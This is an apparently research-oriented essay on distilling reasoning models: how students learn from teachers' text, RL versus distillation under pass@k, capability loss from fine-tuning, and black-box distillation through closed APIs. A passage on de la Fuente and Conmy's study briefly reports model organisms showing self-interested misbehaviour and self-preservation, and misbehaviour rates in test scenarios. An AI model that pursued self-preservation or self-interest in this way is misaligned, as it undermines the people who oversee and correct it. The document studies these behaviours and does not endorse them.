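Guha and colleagues found that R1 outscored QwQ-32B, a later version of Alibaba's reasoning model, by 9 points on one programming test, 8 on GPQA Diamond and 23 on a set of difficult Indian entrance-exam questions, but QwQ produced better students. When trained on coding questions, QwQ's students averaged 44.2 across all tests and R1's averaged 42.3. With mathematics questions, the averages were 44.2 and 41.6. The standard errors were about half a point, so these differences were probably not due to chance.

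One possible explanation is that QwQ and the students both belong to the Qwen family, so QwQ's text may be closer to what the students would have written themselves and easier for them to learn from. A poor match between teacher and student can lead to much lower scores. Students trained on the coding answers of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored 0.5 on the programming tests, compared with 29.5 for QwQ's students.

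Lambert sees the same pattern in the teams behind the leading open recipes, OpenThoughts and Olmo. He says they have had a very hard time switching to the strongest available models as teachers, and that the best teacher is often a smaller, surprising one. If he's right, the leading labs' models may matter less to distillers than their benchmark scores suggest. Restricting access to the best model would leave other good teachers available, and buying its text wouldn't guarantee a better student.

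I expect this to hold only where the weaker teacher can answer most of the questions. Guha and colleagues tested subjects in which QwQ was already very good. In a field where only one model gives useful answers, a distiller would have no comparable substitute. Lambert himself thinks distillation is likely to be most useful when a model moves into a new field, and gives the example of CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American labs are far ahead.

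### What the base model already had

Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that their 1,000 examples taught the student almost nothing new. The student was pre-trained on trillions of tokens, including a great deal of reasoning, and they think fine-tuning "just activates" an ability that was already there. This is the elicitation theory again, and if it's right, distillation can't transfer a capability that the student's base model lacks.

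Their explanation is quite plausible for a set of 1,000 examples, many of them wrong. It also fits the contrast between the 7B and 32B students trained on the same 17,000 examples, since the larger model presumably had more ability to draw out.

The idea that distillation mainly draws out mathematical ability from pre-training is less convincing as an account of DeepSeek's 800,000 examples. Two of the six students, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, are close in size, but Alibaba had specialised the Qwen model in mathematics, while the Llama model is general-purpose. If the idea were right, the Qwen student should have finished far ahead. It scored 55.5% on AIME, compared with 50.4% for the Llama student, and 92.8% on MATH-500, compared with 89.1%. The two were level on GPQA Diamond, and Llama was 2 points ahead on programming.

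A second Llama-based student supports the same conclusion. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano, built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged 53.2 on Guha and colleagues' 12 tests, just behind OpenThinker3's 55.3. However, Nvidia used 3.9 million examples and some RL, so the model may have needed a lot of extra training to make up for its weaker start.

These comparisons count against the simplest version of the elicitation theory, but they don't refute it. DeepSeek doesn't report the two students' scores before distillation, so we don't know how much each one improved. Llama may also have had more hidden mathematical ability than its ordinary scores suggest, as LLaMA-2 did in 2023. A better test would compare pass@k at large k before and after distillation. Muennighoff and colleagues found that the original Qwen model couldn't match their student by taking a majority vote over 64 attempts. But a majority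 vote misses correct answers that the model gives only occasionally, which are the ones that would reveal a hidden ability.

R1-Zero may itself have started with some borrowed reasoning, because V3's pre-training data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek acknowledges this but says it didn't add them on purpose. (Others have accused DeepSeek of deliberately training on American models' outputs.) To address this doubt, DeepSeek ran its RL experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. The score of 22.3% shows that RL can produce a real improvement without examples from a reasoning model, though it is far below R1's 79.8%.

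### How far the results apply in 2026

R1's students are no longer strong models. By December 2025, the 7B reasoning model in the Allen Institute's *Olmo 3* family had overtaken DeepSeek's 7B student. The Olmo model still trailed Alibaba's Qwen 3 models on knowledge, and the Allen Institute thinks this gap was mainly because Alibaba had distilled the small Qwen 3 models from its largest one.

The leading open-weight models of 2026 are much further ahead. Lambert says that for a lab trying to get near GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, fine-tuning on another model's reasoning is the start of a long process that still requires a lot of filtering and RL. He thinks distillation mattered more before labs scaled up RL, because SFT then accounted for more of the total improvement over the base model.

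Nearly all of the 800,000 examples used to train R1's students were single exchanges, mostly about problems with checkable answers, and R1 couldn't use tools such as search engines or calculators. The students therefore provide little evidence about whether text can pass on the ability to do long tasks with tools, which is a large part of what developers now use RL to build.

For a would-be copier, the biggest difference between R1 and closed APIs is access to the reasoning. R1's weights are open, so anyone can run it and record every step it writes, as Bespoke Labs and Guha and colleagues did when they used it as a teacher. Closed APIs mostly withhold their models' reasoning, and Lambert says that data without it is very hard to train on. The share of the gap that R1's students closed is therefore better evidence of what distillation can achieve with full reasoning traces than of what an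 ordinary API customer should expect.

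## Experiments that separate reasoning habits from knowledge

DeepSeek's small student models scored far higher after training on R1's text, but we can't tell from single-attempt scores whether they learned something new or just got better at using what they knew. Measuring pass@k at large k can help, since a base model given hundreds of tries should solve about as many problems as a student that has only become more reliable.

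Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared DeepSeek's 7B student with the Qwen model it started from. They found that the student stayed ahead however many attempts each model got, and concluded that R1's text had given it new ways of reasoning. But two things in R1's text could explain the student's lead. The text shows reasoning habits, such as splitting a problem into parts, checking a result and going back after a mistake. It also contains mathematical knowledge, which might include theorems or methods the student had never learned.

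### Teaching the habits alone

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, tried to separate reasoning habits from knowledge. They call pass@1 "accuracy" and pass@k at large k, usually 256, "capability". Accuracy and capability can move in opposite directions. Suppose one model solves two problems 90% of the time and a third 0.3% of the time, while a second model solves all three 50% of the time. The first model has higher accuracy, 60% to 50%. But over 256 attempts it has only a 54% chance of solving the third problem, so its capability is about 85%, compared with 100% for the second.

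One study compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B: the base model, DeepSeek's student trained on R1's 800,000 examples, and a new student meant to learn only reasoning habits. To train the new student, the researchers had the base model try each of 7,500 competition problems 256 times and dropped the problems it never solved. They then trained the base model on up to four correct answers from QwQ-32B to each remaining problem. Since the base model could already solve these problems at least occasionally, they expected QwQ's answers to teach it to reason better without teaching it new mathematics.

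The habits-only student scored 68% on MATH-500, compared with 60% for the base model. It also beat the base model on AIME 2025 when both had few attempts, but the lead disappeared as the number of attempts grew. DeepSeek's student kept its lead, solving 21 of the 30 problems (70.0%) with 256 attempts. The base model solved 17 (56.7%) with 256 attempts and did no better with 512. When Kim and colleagues repeated the habits-only experiment on a 3B model, the lead again disappeared.

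The difference came from MATH-500 questions that the base model almost never got right. Only DeepSeek's student improved much on these, while both students improved on questions the base model often got right. Kim and colleagues sorted the questions into bands by how many of the base model's 256 attempts were correct. Of the 34 questions with 5 to 16 correct attempts, 10 fell to a lower band for the habits-only student and none did for DeepSeek's. Of the 18 questions with 1 to 4 correct attempts, the habits-only student never solved 7, and DeepSeek's never solved 2. Some of these losses are due to chance, because a model that solves a question once in 256 tries on average has a 37% chance of failing all of another 256. Chance could account for 2 or 3 of the 18, but probably not for 7.

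Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation raises capability only when the teacher's text brings new knowledge. This is plausible, but they inferred the new knowledge without checking R1's text for mathematics that the base model lacked. The habits-only student saw at most about 29,000 examples, compared with 800,000 for DeepSeek's student, and they came from a different teacher. The extra capability of DeepSeek's student could have come from the larger amount of text or its wider range of problems. The habits-only student may also have been taught new knowledge. The base model had solved 97% of the training problems at least once, so the filter removed only about 200 of the 7,500. QwQ's answers to the remaining problems may have contained methods that the student didn't know, even where it could occasionally solve the problem another way.

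A cleaner test would train two copies of a student model on equal amounts of text from one teacher. One copy's text would cover only problems the student sometimes solves, and the other's only problems it never solves. Until someone runs this test, the safer conclusion is that a modest amount of text about problems a student sometimes solves makes it more reliable without widening the range of problems it can solve.

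### Whether RL gives the teacher anything new

How much there is to copy also depends on what RL did for the teacher. The more RL only sharpened abilities from pre-training, the less of the developer's work is hard to copy, because a good open base model already has those abilities.

Yue and colleagues argue that RL mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach. They compared base models with RL-trained versions on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL versions did better on the first attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. In one experiment, they used RL to train Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 mathematics problems, then tested it on those and on 821 new ones.

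| RL steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On the new problems, most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss in pass@256 came later. The choice of RL algorithm made little difference. Six algorithms scored between 67.0 and 69.7 at pass@256 on these problems, close to the base model's 69.1.

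A model given 256 attempts will sometimes reach the right number through bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's successful answers to the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. The pattern also held in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. On AIME 2024, a 7B base model given many attempts solved 23 of the 30 problems, including all 19 that its RL version solved.

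Kim and colleagues' explanation is that a hard problem gives no training signal when every attempt fails, so the easier problems in the batch determine how the model changes. Those changes can make already rare correct answers to the hard problem even rarer.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports results consistent with Yue and colleagues' findings on short RL runs. It examined 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5B model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Much of what short RL taught was how to format an answer, though longer training also improved reasoning modestly.

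Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer RL, or RL in which a model acts over many steps, would go further. The best evidence that RL can extend a model's abilities comes from Zhang, Neubig and Yue's *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025). They trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic stories, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. Pre-training covered problems that took 2 to 10 operations. On problems of that length, RL raised pass@1 but left pass@128 unchanged, as Yue and colleagues had found. But RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 on longer problems by up to 42%. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, so lucky guesses can't explain the gain. RL on problems that were much too easy or too hard did not produce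 this gain.

This may explain why the earlier results conflict. Pre-training covers ordinary mathematics and programming so thoroughly that RL adds little at large k. RL can help more where the base model is weak, if some of the model's attempts succeed.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied how often pre-training included stories in a second setting, such as schools instead of zoos. Half of the later RL problems used that setting. When the second setting made up 0.1% or less of pre-training, RL failed to transfer the arithmetic skill to it. When simple two-operation examples in that setting made up 1%, RL worked even on 20-operation problems. These models had only 100 million parameters, so 1% shouldn't be taken as a threshold for production models, but the result suggests that RL works only if the model already has some basic familiarity with a field.

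Evidence from larger models is more ambiguous. *KARL* (2026) describes a search agent trained with RL from the open-weight model GLM 4.5 Air. After three rounds of training, the agent's best score in two attempts beat the original model's best in sixteen. This is a large gain on a kind of multi-step task that Yue and colleagues hadn't tested. But the original model might still catch up if given more than sixteen attempts, since the base models in Yue and colleagues' study sometimes needed hundreds.

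What a model learns from RL also depends on the type of reward. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a 1.7B-parameter model produced a target behaviour about 0.5% of the time. Ordinary RL, which rewarded only complete success, failed to teach it, but rewards for partial progress raised the rate to nearly 50%. Whether this counts as a new ability depends on how many attempts are allowed, because a model with a 0.5% success rate has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 tries. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for the failure of ordinary RL. When rewards depend only on the final outcome, improving much on the base model can, in the worst case, require exponentially many scored attempts.

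RL seems mostly to sharpen existing ability in well-covered fields, but it can extend ability where the base model is weak but sometimes succeeds. Zhang and colleagues saw real gains on difficult tasks that the model solved only occasionally, and frontier developers pay for tasks like these. Some frontier abilities are therefore probably new, though none of these studies tested a frontier developer's own RL.

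### Copying what RL added

Even sharpening is worth copying, since most users want a correct answer on the first try. Kim and colleagues tested whether a model can acquire it by training on text. They trained each of two base models on correct answers from its own RL-trained version and, for comparison, on correct answers from the base model itself.

| Model | 1.5B, MATH-500 accuracy | 3B, MATH-500 accuracy |
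|---|---|---|
| Base model | 62.6 | 54.9 |
| Base model trained on its own correct answers | 63.4 | 58.7 |
| Base model trained on the RL version's correct answers | 74.2 | 64.5 |
| RL version | 74.8 | 63.6 |

Training on the RL version's text closed 95% of the gap for the 1.5B model and slightly more than 100% for the 3B model. Training on the base models' own correct answers closed much less of it, so RL had improved the solutions, not just made correct ones more frequent. Kim and colleagues couldn't identify what had improved. The RL models' answers weren't longer than the base models' and had fewer phrases like "let's verify".

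These results fit DeepSeek's experience with Dev3, the full-sized model that learned its reasoning from text and matched the model that generated that text. In both cases, the student and teacher started from the same base model, the student trained on complete solutions, and the tests resembled the training problems. An API customer's student usually has a different base model from the teacher's, which can cause problems.

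### When another model's text lowers the score

Training on a stronger model's text can make a student model worse, even at tasks unrelated to the text. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) studied a version of Qwen3-32B trained on 9,963 examples in which Claude Opus reasoned from a philosophy of impermanence. The training reduced self-interested misbehaviour, as intended, but it also lowered the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, from 70% to 48%.

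A likely explanation is that the student picks up an unfamiliar style of reasoning and uses it badly. To test this, de la Fuente and Conmy added 2,956 of Qwen's own answers to general prompts unrelated to the philosophy. The model then scored 68.7%, avoiding about 94% of the loss. With Claude Sonnet's answers to the same prompts, it scored only 38.9%. Evidently the student needed examples in its own style, and general practice was not enough.

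They also trained a 4B Qwen model on text about animal welfare and self-preservation that different models had rewritten. Its GPQA score fell from about 73% to 57–60% when GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5 rewrote the text, but only to 67–69% when the larger Qwen3.6-27B did, about the same as when the student rewrote the text itself. This may help to explain why Guha and colleagues got better Qwen students from QwQ than from the stronger R1. On a sample of MMLU questions, which mostly test knowledge, the animal-welfare students showed no clear difference between text rewritten by Qwen and text rewritten by the other models. This is consistent with damage mainly to reasoning habits, although the loss on mathematics was similar whichever model rewrote the text.

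The loss went beyond a change of style. In one of the 32B runs, the model gave a final answer to only 71% of the GPQA questions, compared with 98% for the original model, and allowing longer answers didn't help. It was also less accurate than the original on the questions it finished.

The timing of the repair also mattered. When the model trained on Qwen's own text after the Claude text, instead of on a mixture of the two, its GPQA score recovered fully, to 71%. But it misbehaved in 41% of the test scenarios, about as often as before any of this training, compared with 4% for the mixture. A student that goes back to its old style may also lose what the teacher taught it. De la Fuente and Conmy showed this for a trained behaviour, but facts or problem-solving methods might last longer.

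Other experiments show that lost reasoning can come back quickly. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), a model trained repeatedly on the same solutions nearly stopped reasoning after further training on answers alone. Its typical response was 103 tokens long, compared with 1,294 for a model trained on each solution once. The first model was much worse in practice until a few training updates on how to reason restored most of its ability. Even examples with almost no mathematics helped.

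*Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) reports that a 14B Qwen model trained on chemistry answers without the reasoning got better at chemistry questions but rapidly lost its ability to write out valid reasoning. A chemistry benchmark would have shown only the improvement. Training on answers alone resembles what a closed API's customer can do.

*How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) first considers poor answers and easy prompts as causes of severe losses in programming, then traces the losses to a mismatch of style. Its remedy is to have the teacher and student take turns writing the training text. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* reports that a lower learning rate, which makes each update smaller, avoids much of the damage from training on a specialised field, though it found no method that removed the damage completely.

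This loss does little to protect a model, because a competent distiller can avoid or repair most of it. It does matter when interpreting failed distillation experiments, because a student model that scores lower after training may have learned something useful but be reasoning too badly to show it.

### What teacher text can supply in a specialised field

Expertise in a field such as biology combines public facts, unpublished knowledge, and skill in using both. A teacher model's outputs can supply each to a different degree.

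A strong open base model will have been trained on many of the public facts in textbooks and papers. Teacher text can add missing ones, but fine-tuning teaches facts slowly and can make a model invent others, as the 2024 work on new knowledge and hallucination found. The user can often put the relevant paper in the prompt instead. Withholding a teacher's answers therefore does little to protect public facts, although a good teacher saves its user from having to find out which facts matter.

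Unpublished knowledge includes failed experiments, a company's private data and the tacit knowledge researchers gain through practice, such as how to tell early that a procedure is going wrong. A teacher model can pass this on only if it has learned it and includes it in its answers. Developers can buy some of this knowledge, for example by paying specialists to write tasks and grade answers. The distiller then has to ask the right questions and may be unable to check the answers. Some tacit knowledge, such as manual technique, may never appear in text. But where a teacher model does have unpublished knowledge, its answers may be the only source, so this is where withholding answers gives the most protection.

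Training on a teacher's outputs is best at transferring skill in combining facts, provided that the student knows the basics. This skill includes choosing which facts bear on a problem, working through several steps and noticing when a result can't be right. Much of it applies across fields. Only 1.3% of the examples DeepSeek used for its students, or about 10,000, were in science, but its 32B student closed more than half of the gap to R1 on GPQA Diamond. The student had some practice in science, but it probably learned much of the skill from mathematics and code.

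A developer who blocks only biology answers would leave that general skill available in the rest of the model's text. The block would still withhold judgment that comes from experience in biology, such as which published results to trust or which of several plausible approaches is likely to work. This judgment is partly skill and partly unpublished knowledge, and mathematics problems can't teach it. None of the experiments above measured how much expert performance depends on it, since nearly all used questions with answers that a program can check.

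## On-policy distillation and the limits of seeing only text

A teacher's finished answers show the student how to continue text the teacher wrote, but rarely how to recover from the student's own mistakes. R1's reasoning traces contain corrections, but the mistakes they correct are R1's, which may be quite different from a 7B model's. The longer the task, the more chances the student has to reach a situation its training never covered.

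### How errors compound

Researchers who taught machines to steer by copying human drivers met this problem long before there were large language models. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad it can get. Suppose a task takes T steps, each step costs at most 1, and the student departs from the expert with probability ε in the situations the expert would reach. If J is the expected total cost, then

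J(student) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

One factor of T appears because the student can make its first mistake at any of T steps, and the other because, in the worst case, it then gets every later step wrong. With ε at 0.1%, this worst-case student gets about 5 steps wrong on average in a 100-step task and about 368 in a 1,000-step task. A student that recovered immediately after each mistake would average 0.1 wrong steps in the shorter task and 1 in the longer one.

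Ross and colleagues' remedy, called DAgger, lets the student act and asks the expert what it would have done in each situation the student reached. It adds those answers to the training data, retrains the student and repeats. The bound becomes

J(student) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

Here ε is the error rate in the student's own situations, and u is the most that one wrong step can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the total loss grows only in proportion to T. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

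The T² bound describes a worst case, and later theory shows that copying finished demonstrations often does better. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses copying with the logarithmic loss, which SFT uses. The paper shows that the number of demonstrations needed doesn't have to grow with task length if the total reward stays on a fixed scale and the student can represent the expert exactly. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks didn't make the copies worse, and small tests on language generation mostly showed the same. The theory is less favourable when the expert acts partly at random, as a language model does when it samples tokens. The squared growth can then return if every step earns its own reward and mistakes aren't recoverable.

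A 7B student can't represent a 671B teacher exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that in such cases, training on next-token prediction can leave a student with many times the error of the best student of its kind, and that this multiple grows at least in proportion to the length of the text. So a student as capable as its teacher may need only text, while a much smaller one has more to gain from correction. DeepSeek's results fit this, since the full-sized Dev3 matched the model it learned from and the six smaller students fell short of R1, though their size alone might explain that.

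### Scoring the student's own text

On-policy distillation applies DAgger's idea to language models. The student writes and the teacher scores each token. In the version that Thinking Machines describes, training repeats four steps:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads that answer and computes the probability it would have given to each token, without writing anything itself.
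3. Each token gets a score, the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's.
4. An RL update makes tokens with high scores more likely and tokens with low scores less likely.

Averaged over what the student might write next, the score is the negative of the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(student ‖ teacher) = Σᵥ p_S(v) · log[p_S(v) / p_T(v)]

The sum runs over every possible next token v, and p_S and p_T are the student's and teacher's probabilities for that token given the text so far. This reverse divergence weights each token by p_S, so training concentrates on tokens the student is likely to write. SFT reduces the forward divergence, which swaps p_S and p_T and therefore weights each token by the teacher's probability.

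Suppose the student is working out how many eggs there are in 6 rows of 8 and has written "To find the total, we". The example below uses invented probabilities and only three possible next words.

| Next word | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Score if the student writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| add | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.48 |
| multiply | 0.30 | 0.80 | +0.98 |
| draw | 0.10 | 0.15 | +0.41 |

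If the student writes "add", its score is ln(0.05/0.60), or −2.48, and the update makes "add" less likely there. The average score is −1.16, so the reverse divergence is 1.16. Once the student's probabilities match the teacher's, every score is zero.

In a real example from Thinking Machines, a 4B student treats a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic and does not account for the ice melting. The largest penalties fall on the words that begin the misguided lines of reasoning. The wrong final answer gets almost no penalty, because it follows from what the student has already written.

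On-policy distillation can strengthen only what the student already sometimes writes, which limits its use for teaching specialised knowledge. RL has the same limit. If the student gave "multiply" a probability of 0.0001, writing it would score about +9, but the student would write it only once in 10,000 tries. SFT, by contrast, trains the student on the word every time the teacher uses it. Thinking Machines therefore starts with SFT, and notes that a student without the relevant knowledge often begins with a zero probability of writing the right tokens. For a model meant to answer questions about its own company, Thinking Machines first trained the model on internal documents, then used on-policy distillation for the behaviour expected of an assistant.

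### What Alibaba and Thinking Machines measured

The best-known result comes from Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Alibaba started with an 8B model that had already learned from larger Qwen3 models' answers, then trained one copy with RL and another with on-policy distillation, using only mathematics and programming questions for both. Pass@64 scores are in brackets.

| Qwen3-8B after | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
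|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on teachers' answers | 55.0 (90.0) | 42.8 (83.3) | 42.0 | 55.6 | not given |
| then RL | 67.6 (90.0) | 55.5 (83.3) | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| then on-policy distillation | 74.4 (93.3) | 65.5 (86.7) | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation did better than RL on every test and used a tenth of the computing time. Alibaba's teachers for its small models were Qwen3-32B, which scored 81.4% on AIME 2024, and Qwen3-235B-A22B, which scored 85.7%. If Qwen3-32B taught this student, distillation closed 73% of the remaining gap between student and teacher, and RL closed 48%. If Qwen3-235B-A22B was the teacher, distillation closed 63% and RL closed 41%.

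Alibaba also argues that distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve, because pass@64 rose after distillation but not after RL. The RL result agrees with Yue and colleagues' findings. But each exam has only 30 problems, so the rise after distillation is one extra problem per exam, which is too small a difference to confirm Alibaba's claim.

As with R1's students, the 1,800 hours don't include what it took to build the teacher. Alibaba had first trained its large models with RL, which raised the 235B model's AIME 2024 score from 70.1% to 85.1%.

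Thinking Machines repeated the experiment with public tools. It fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 OpenThoughts 3 prompts with answers by QwQ-32B, which brought the model to 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, using about 77,000 prompts, then raised the score to 70%. Thinking Machines estimates that reaching 70% by SFT alone would have taken about 2 million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much computation, depending on whether the teacher's answers already existed. This estimate extrapolates a trend from 400,000 prompts to 2 million.

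According to a side note in the post, the teacher was Qwen3-8B, which worked slightly better than the Qwen3-32B model that the main text names as the teacher and uses to calculate costs. Qwen3-8B is Alibaba's post-trained version of the student's base model, so the experiment shows that on-policy distillation can transfer much of one model's post-training to an untuned copy of the same base. Alibaba reports 76.0% for Qwen3-8B, which means the student closed roughly 60% of the gap that remained after SFT. A student built on a different base from its teacher's could do worse.

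It's less clear how much of the benefit comes from having the student write the text. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) used Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models and varied two things independently: who wrote the text and which divergence training minimized. Results stayed strong with the forward divergence whoever wrote the text, but student-written text worked better with the reverse divergence. Student-written text also helped the models with harder versions of an arithmetic puzzle, but that advantage didn't reliably last through later RL.

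*When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (Nvidia, 2026) collected the student's answers once, before training, and reused them throughout with the teacher's probabilities. On competition mathematics, this often worked better than collecting fresh answers during training. Much of the strength of on-policy distillation may therefore come from the teacher's probabilities for every token, and one set of them may be enough.

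### Long tasks with tools

Compounding error should matter most for agents, which take actions with tools and see the result of each before choosing the next. A wrong edit to a file changes what the agent sees afterwards. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) measures the mismatch between the situations that student and expert models reach in software engineering, and treats it as a central difficulty in training agents on expert demonstrations.

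Plain on-policy distillation also struggles on long tasks, even though it ought to help. *TCOD* (2026) reports that training became unstable and performance fell because the divergence between student and teacher grew with every turn. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) describes the same pattern, with the teacher assigning lower probability to the student's text as a task went on. Longer training didn't fix this.

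*SAGE-OPD* (2026) offers an explanation that fits Ross and colleagues' condition on recovery. After an early mistake, the student may be in a situation the teacher would never have reached, where the teacher's judgment is less reliable. For example, a teacher that has never left a code repository half broken may be unable to repair one. In such cases, u in the bound is large, and correcting the student on its own path loses much of its advantage.

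Most proposed remedies keep the student closer to the teacher's path for a while. *TCOD* begins with short stretches of a task and lengthens them. The curriculum method has the teacher take some turns early in training and gradually hands all of them to the student. *SAGE-OPD* gives less weight to the teacher's scores where they seem unreliable. Such schedules may need redesigning for longer tasks. *Collect for Coverage, Replay with Evidence* (2026) found that an earlier method, which favours the first turns of stored attempts, didn't carry over to tasks of tens or hundreds of turns.

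One remedy doesn't need the teacher's probabilities. The 2025 work on software engineering had the student and the expert each write part of an attempt, so that the expert's part showed how to continue from a situation the student had created. The student then trained on these combined attempts by SFT. Passing the unit tests wasn't enough to identify good examples, so the data needed more filtering.

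These results are evidence that long tasks are hard to distil, but they don't show that a student can't learn them from text alone. The instability appeared in on-policy distillation with full access to the teacher, and none of these works measures how much of a closed model's skill at long tasks a student gains from API text. Developers do use on-policy distillation for agents. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes using it to merge separate models for software engineering, terminal use and other work into one.

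### What a closed API leaves out

On-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities for tokens the student wrote, but a closed API returns only text the teacher wrote. *SODA* (2026) calls this the practical reality of distilling from models such as GPT-5 or Claude. Estimating the probabilities by repeated sampling would take many paid requests for every token, and an answer can run to thousands of tokens.

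Even a teacher with public weights may not work directly with on-policy distillation, because its tokenizer may differ from the student's. A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, and each model family tends to have its own. If the student writes a word as one token and the teacher splits it into two, their probabilities can't be compared token by token.

Alibaba's result is therefore weak evidence about what an API customer can achieve. The customer can do the first stage, SFT on the teacher's answers, but not the second, which added 19 points on AIME 2024 and requires the teacher's token probabilities. An open-weight teacher would provide them, so a distiller may have to choose between text from the best closed model and full access to a weaker open one.

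### A learned judge in place of probabilities

Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, tried to score the student's own answers using only the teacher's text. They train a second model, the discriminator, to tell the two apart. It reads a prompt with an answer and returns a single number, D, and training makes this loss small:

−log σ(D(teacher's answer) − D(student's answer))

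The function σ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If the discriminator scores the teacher's answer 2 and the student's 0, it assigns an 88% probability to the correct labeling, and its loss is 0.13. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. The student trains by RL with D as its reward, so it learns to write answers the discriminator can't distinguish from the teacher's. The discriminator keeps training as the student improves. When Ye and colleagues froze the discriminator, the student learned within about 300 steps to get high scores with answers of up to 1,300 tokens, far longer than the teacher's.

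The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, a closed OpenAI model, which answered 200,000 prompts from a public set of chats. Training the 14B student took about 30 hours on 16 GPUs. GPT-4o then graded each model's answers to 500 held-out prompts from the same set, and GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7.

| Student | Before distillation | SFT on the teacher's answers | With the discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
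| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

Training with the discriminator beat plain SFT for every student. For the 3B Qwen model, it closed 53% of the gap to GPT-5-Chat, compared with 29% for SFT. The two Llama models gained only about half a point over SFT. On three other sets of prompts, training with the discriminator raised every student's score, while SFT raised scores slightly or not at all, and sometimes lowered them. Human judges also preferred the answers of students trained with the discriminator more than half the time in almost all comparisons.

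Ye and colleagues describe the 14B student as comparable to its teacher, but these tests barely distinguish between strong models. Before any distillation, Qwen2.5-14B was already within 1.7 points of GPT-5-Chat, and on one of the other sets, the 80 Vicuna questions from 2023, it led 50.0 to 49.9. A test on which a 14B model from 2024 ties with GPT-5-Chat doesn't measure the abilities that GPT-5-Chat's developers paid to develop. The new method also made the 14B student's answers about a third longer, which may have raised the scores GPT-4o gave them.

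The student may also have learned mostly style from the discriminator. Ye and colleagues say their method captures the teacher's "global stylistic characteristics", whereas SFT copies its local phrasing. A discriminator only has to learn what distinguishes the teacher's answers, and if layout and tone are enough, its score need not depend on whether the facts are right. Ye and colleagues didn't test mathematics, programming or science with checkable answers. They also capped answers at 1,536 tokens, which leaves little room for long reasoning, and a discriminator can't compare reasoning when an API withholds the trace.

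Baseten's *Distillation without the dark*, a February 2026 post from a company that sells model training, reports a smaller replication. Baseten spent around ten hours training a 4B Qwen model on about 20,000 answers from GPT-5.2. GPT-4o rated the resulting model above a student that had only the initial SFT, but below GPT-5.2. This makes it more likely that the method works outside Microsoft, where Ye and colleagues developed it, but Baseten used the same kind of evaluation, with the same weaknesses.

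### The teacher as grader

A simpler substitute is to have the teacher grade the student's answers. The teacher returns a score or a comment as text, so this works through an API, and the student trains on the score with RL. Some distillers have reportedly used Claude this way. As in on-policy distillation, the feedback applies to the student's own mistakes, but there is much less of it. A score out of ten carries at most about 3.3 bits for the whole answer, while the teacher's probabilities give a separate correction for every token.

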